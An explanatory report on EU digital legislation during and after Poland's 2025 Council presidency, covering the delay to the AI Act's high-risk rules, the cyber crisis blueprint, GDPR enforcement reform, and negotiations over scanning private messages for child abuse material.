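At first the Commission seemed to rule out any delay. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission kept to this for general-purpose models, and their providers' duties began on time on 2 August 2025. The Commission's November proposal, in the version the Council of the EU circulated, describes these duties as already applying.

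A delay to the high-risk rules was still undecided. Pinsent Masons reports that Virkkunen had promised a decision by the end of August, depending on whether the standards were ready. A group of business leaders was asking for a two-year delay.

Denmark, which took over the presidency in July, supported a pause more openly than Poland had. On 10 October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of companies, "If they can't comply, what's the point?" According to Stieffatre, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported the idea. At a roundtable in September, some governments wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted". The Commission still appeared reluctant.

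On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the delay anyway, as part of a digital omnibus on AI. TVP Info's *UE wycofuje się z regulacji AI* attributes the change partly to months of pressure from several member states and the Trump administration, and names Poland among the countries that called for a postponement.

In *Podsumowanie wyników konsultacji* (2026), a summary of its public consultation, Poland's digital ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) wrote that the proposals contained elements of the presidency's report. Its examples included an EU-level sandbox and more relief for small firms, but not the delay.

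### Poland's position in the 2026 talks

The Commission's proposal made the start of the high-risk rules conditional, much as Standerski had suggested. Once the Commission decided that standards and other tools were available, the rules would apply six months later for listed uses such as recruitment, and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. If it made no such decision, the rules would still start on a final date. The delay for listed uses could last up to 16 months, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

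Six of the 13 organisations and companies in the ministry's consultation, including Meta and the Polish Chamber of Commerce, objected to the condition, arguing that companies couldn't plan around a date that depended on a future Commission decision. They wanted one date, set in advance, for all high-risk systems. Some also wanted an unconditional delay of two years.

Most of the evidence on Poland's own position in the talks concerns other parts of the omnibus. In February 2026 it asked for clearer privacy safeguards where companies use sensitive data to check for bias. It also wanted to move at least some of the responsibility for AI literacy from companies to governments and the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. On the timetable, the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji summary describes Poland as "sceptical" but does not make clear whether it was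 sceptical of the delay itself or of the Commission's power to decide when the delay ended.

Other Polish institutions took different positions. In the Senate of the Republic of Poland's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026), the Senate's EU affairs committee supported clarifying the requirements, but not postponing or lowering them. According to the *Informacja dla Sejmu i Senatu RP o udziale Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w pracach* (2026) from Poland's foreign ministry (Ministerstwo Spraw Zagranicznych), Poland had argued in late 2025 that the omnibuses were a good start but that the EU should go beyond simplification and discuss repealing laws that harmed competitiveness. The ministry was writing about EU law in general, not the AI Act.

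### Why the final dates are fixed

The Council soon dropped the condition. Cyprus, which held the presidency in the first half of 2026, drafted a compromise in January that set fixed dates and gave the Commission no power to start the rules early (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines*). Governments agreed their negotiating position on 13 March, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), and reached a deal with Parliament in early May.

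Standerski welcomed the deal, but the remarks quoted in XYZ's *EU softens AI rules in bid to boost competitiveness* are about labelling AI-generated content and the EU-level sandbox, not the new dates. The employers' organisation ZPP welcomed the predictability of the dates in its *Komentarz w sprawie uproszczenia zasad wdrażania AI Act w ramach pakietu Digital* (2026), saying this would help companies plan investments and budgets.

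The Council adopted the law on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The table shows when a company selling a program that ranks job applicants would have to comply under each version of the rules, depending on when the standards are ready. It assumes that the Commission confirms the standards are ready on the day they are finished. Standerski did not specify a final deadline or any extra time for companies after the standards were ready.

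| Version | Standards ready on 1 March 2027 | Standards ready on 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Standerski's conditional delay | 1 March 2027 at the earliest | 1 March 2028 at the earliest |
| Commission's proposal | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Law adopted in June 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

If the standards are ready in March 2027, the company gets nine months to apply them, three more than under the Commission's proposal. If they are not ready until March 2028, it has to comply three months before they exist, which is the situation Standerski wanted to avoid. In return, the EU would have to change the law again to postpone the rules further, even if the standards are late.

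## What happened to cybersecurity, data protection and child-safety laws?

Cybersecurity was Poland's first digital priority. Polish officials presented their plans to the Council's working party on cyber issues on 8 January 2025, and the first item was a revision of the EU's plan for handling large cyberattacks (Council of the EU, *Priorities of the Polish Presidency for the HWPCI*, 2025).

### The Warsaw Call

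On 4 and 5 March, the ministers responsible for digital policy met informally in Warsaw to discuss only cybersecurity. HSS's *Information security during the Polish Presidency* (2025) describes it as the first meeting of its kind. The ministers unanimously adopted the Warsaw Call, a declaration with thirteen recommendations. ECCC's *Warsaw Call Declaration emphasises the role of investments* (2025) quotes one of them, which is to coordinate cybersecurity investment better and to link civilian and defence spending. Ministers also wanted better coordination and incident response at EU level, according to IEU Monitoring (2025).

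Ministers agreed the Warsaw Call at an informal meeting, which can't adopt law, so it was not binding. Many governments were also late in implementing NIS2, a binding 2022 directive that requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and banking to protect themselves against cyberattacks. In February 2025, 20 of the 27 member states, including Poland, had not passed the national laws needed for NIS2, as Kroet reports in *Poland to ask EU telecom ministers to sign cybersecurity declaration in Warsaw*.

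### The plan for a large cyberattack

The Commission proposed a new version of the Cyber Blueprint on 24 February 2025, and ministers adopted it on 6 June, according to CCB's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025). It sets out who should do what when a cyberattack is too large for one country to handle or has a significant impact on at least two.

Suppose attackers disable a company whose software hospitals in Poland, Czechia and Germany use for patient records. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), the response would go roughly like this:

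1. Each country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) helps its own hospitals. National governments keep the main responsibility throughout.
2. The three teams share what they find through the CSIRTs network, and look together for the cause and a fix. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the network combine the national reports.
3. The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe, which brings together the national authorities for cyber crises, on whether this counts as a large-scale incident. With hospitals in three countries affected, it probably does.
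4. EU-CyCLONe works out the consequences, such as how many hospitals are turning patients away. It suggests measures and briefs the Council.
5. A country that needs more experts can call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which should provide them within 24 hours of the request.
6. Ministers decide on a political response. If a foreign state was behind the attack, this could include sanctions.
7. If the crisis is serious enough, the Council presidency can activate the EU's general arrangements for political crises, known as IPCR, and call the main participants to roundtables.

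The last step is one of the few cases in which a presidency does more than chair. It must consult the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, where appropriate, the affected countries, but it makes the decision itself unless a member state has invoked the EU treaties' solidarity clause. This power comes from a binding 2018 Council decision, not from the blueprint.

The blueprint replaced a 2017 Commission recommendation and kept its division into technical, operational and political levels. The main change is that it covers bodies and laws created since 2017, including EU-CyCLONe, the Cybersecurity Reserve and NIS2. It also defines a large-scale incident and a cyber crisis, and provides for a yearly programme of exercises.

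Like its predecessor, the blueprint is a recommendation, so governments can ignore it without breaking EU law, although some of the duties it describes are binding under other laws. Ministers also left some important work for later. EU-CyCLONe had two years to agree a common scale for the severity of incidents, and until then two countries could rate the same attack differently. The Commission had until the end of 2026 to propose a set of secure communication tools, with agreement due a year later. Civil-military cooperation was one of Gawkowski's main themes in Warsaw, and in the blueprint ministers asked the civilian networks to "identify possible ways" of working with their military counterparts, for example through joint meetings.

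At the same meeting, ministers approved conclusions on reliable and resilient connectivity. The conclusions list possible ways to keep networks running, such as using several types of network that work together, and emphasise satellites and undersea cables, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (2025). Recent damage to cables in the Baltic Sea had made the issue more urgent. These conclusions are not binding either.

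### Faster GDPR enforcement across borders

The regulation on GDPR enforcement was different because it was a binding law and Poland negotiated it with Parliament on the Council's behalf. If a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian data protection authority about a social network with its EU headquarters in Dublin, the Irish authority leads the investigation under the GDPR. The Austrian authority stays in contact with her and can object to the Irish draft decision. But the GDPR leaves much of the procedure to national law, and differences in how countries handle complaints and hear the parties slowed cases down. In October 2022, the European Data Protection Board sent the Commission a "wish list" of procedures to harmonise, and the Commission proposed the regulation in July 2023, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

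Poland inherited well-advanced negotiations. Two of its papers, both called *Discussion paper*, show what was still in dispute. In February, according to the Council of the EU's first *Discussion paper* (2025), Parliament was ready to drop its detailed requirements for the content of final decisions. In return, it wanted complainants to receive a description of the main reasons for a decision and, on request, a copy without confidential information.

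Parliament also wanted every complaint to end in a legally binding decision that the complainant could challenge in court. Governments could accept the principle but not the words "legally binding decision". In March, Poland used the Council of the EU's second *Discussion paper* (2025) to suggest "measure" instead, as long as the complainant had an effective legal remedy against it.

Deadlines were harder. Parliament wanted the lead authority to get the European Data Protection Board's consent before it took extra time, while governments wanted to leave authorities some discretion. Poland proposed a compromise in three steps:

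- The lead authority could extend its own deadline.
- Another authority involved in the case could object, but not stop the extension.
- If the lead authority then missed the extended deadline as well, the law would presume that the case was urgent.

That presumption would have mattered because the GDPR lets an authority take temporary measures in its own country in urgent cases. In the example, the Austrian authority could have acted against the social network in Austria without waiting for the Irish authority.

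The Polish presidency and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 16 June 2025, as Bracy reports in *EU reaches provisional agreement to speed up cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Until now there has been no overall time limit. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to finish its investigation, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months. The Council adopted the regulation on 17 November 2025, under the Danish presidency, and it applies from 2 April 2027. If the Irish authority took on the complaint from Vienna in May 2027, it would have until August 2028 to investigate, or August 2029 if the case was especially complex.

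### A late question about the GDPR itself

The enforcement regulation did not change people's rights or companies' duties under the GDPR. *EU chair seeks input on future of GDPR* (Tar, 2025) reports that on 20 June, in its last days as chair, Poland sent governments questions about possible reforms to them, to prepare for the Commission's review of digital law. The paper was for a working party on 25 June (Austrian Parliament, *Discussion paper on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, 2025), so Denmark would have to deal with most of the answers. It went further than Poland's March questions on applying the GDPR and the AI Act, but it was only a non-binding request for views.

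The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and the main one was to the definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace the names in patient records with codes, keep the key, and give the records to a research company. Under the proposal, the records might not count as personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients.

Many governments thought this changed too much. The Council's first compromise text, drafted under Cyprus in 2026, deleted both the new definition and a new article on such coded data, as Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports. It left the question to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. Governments had been willing to delay parts of the AI Act, but they were much more cautious about changing the basic concepts of a law that companies had been applying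 for years.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse

The regulation on child sexual abuse material, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, was the hardest digital law on Poland's agenda. It would let authorities issue "detection orders" requiring a service to search for images of abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The orders could cover private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read.

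EU privacy law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages. A temporary exception, due to expire on 3 April 2026, allowed messaging services to voluntarily scan messages for abuse. The dispute was about whether to make this scanning compulsory.

#### The case for compulsory scanning

Under a voluntary system, each company decides whether to look and can stop at any time. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), only Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently look. With an order, detection would depend on the danger to children on a service rather than on its owner's preferences.

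Scanning can also find offenders whom nobody suspects. Many victims are too young to report abuse or depend on their abuser, so if police can search only suspects' messages, they may never discover the abuser. Supporters of the Commission's proposal therefore opposed an exemption for encrypted services. With an exemption, offenders would know which services to use, and a company could end detection on its service by switching on encryption.

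The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of abuse from the internet, argues that the technology for matching known images already works and protects privacy, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

#### The privacy case against it

Almost everyone whose messages a service scanned would be innocent and would have given no reason for suspicion. The provider of an encrypted service can't read the messages, so software on each user's phone would have to check them before encryption, which is called client-side scanning. In a 2021 paper, security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception. Once the software is on every phone, a later government could also order it to look for other things.

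Mistakes are another problem. Software finds known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with a database. Detecting new images or grooming is much less reliable, because the software has to classify what a picture shows or what a conversation means. If a service carried a billion daily messages and its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent messages a day. In late 2026, nearly 600 researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

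The case for scanning is strongest for known abuse images on unencrypted services, where the technology is accurate and the main objection is that it searches people who aren't suspected of anything. The case is much weaker for grooming and for encrypted messages, where the risks of error and weakened security are greater. But limiting searches to suspects would leave some abuse undiscovered.

#### Poland's compromise

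Earlier presidencies had all kept some form of compulsory detection, according to *16 countries burned Poland's bridges on the CSA Regulation* (2025) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the Commission's proposal. In January 2025, Poland removed the detection orders and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent. Its text protected encryption and ruled out client-side scanning, but encrypted services would still have had other duties under the law.

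To win over supporters of compulsory scanning, Poland added a review clause under which the Commission would assess within three years whether mandatory detection was legally and technically possible. Poland also proposed national prevention strategies and less paperwork for companies. EDRi welcomed much of this but worried that the review could bring back detection orders, and that companies would feel pressure to scan because the text counted voluntary scanning as a way to reduce risk.

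One source in Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material* called the first discussion, on 5 February, constructive, but the text still lacked a majority. EDRi counted 16 governments against it and 11 that supported it or took no position. There was no formal vote. EDRi based its count on the positions governments took on the January text and found no change in the minutes of later meetings.

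The Council needs at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population to adopt a text. The 11 had only 42.43% of the population, so Poland would have been far short even if all the undecided governments had agreed. The 16 had enough countries to pass their own text but only 57.57% of the population. Each side could therefore block the other. Poland offered the larger group a review instead of the orders those governments wanted, and they had little reason to accept while they could hope for a better text from the next presidency.

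Poland revised the draft regulation twice but kept the voluntary approach. It ended the technical talks on 23 May, and in June it gave ministers the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2025), which acknowledged that there was no agreement. Poland also warned that the new law would probably not be ready before the temporary exception expired, and invited the Commission to consider extending the exception. Denmark then took over the negotiations.

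#### From Denmark to the current talks

Denmark's first proposal, on 1 July, brought back compulsory detection, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material*, but by October it was clear that this could not get a majority either. Denmark then removed the detection orders, and in November 2025 governments agreed a position based on voluntary scanning, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Its main features were close to those of the text they had refused to support in the spring. The failure of Denmark's first proposal had probably made the voluntary approach look like the only one that could pass.

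| Version | Scanning of private messages | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Compulsory if authorities order it | Included |
| Parliament, November 2023 | Compulsory, but only as a last resort and with a judicial authority's approval | Excluded |
| Poland, January 2025 | Voluntary | Excluded |
| Denmark, July 2025 | Compulsory if authorities order it | Included |
| Council, November 2025 | Voluntary | Excluded |

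The Council's position allowed negotiations with Parliament to begin, but the talks were too slow to prevent the gap Poland had warned about. The temporary exception expired in April 2026, and governments did not adopt a new one until 23 July. The new exception lasts until 3 April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted services, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

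*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth round of political talks, in late September 2026, produced no deal on private messages. Parliament wanted compulsory orders aimed at particular targets, while the Council wanted companies to remain free to scan unencrypted messages more widely, so the compulsory option no longer meant more surveillance than the voluntary one. Governments feared that companies would find less abuse if they could search only individual users' messages.

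Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But Reuter reports that Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, has proposed deleting the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December. That day, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If those talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028.
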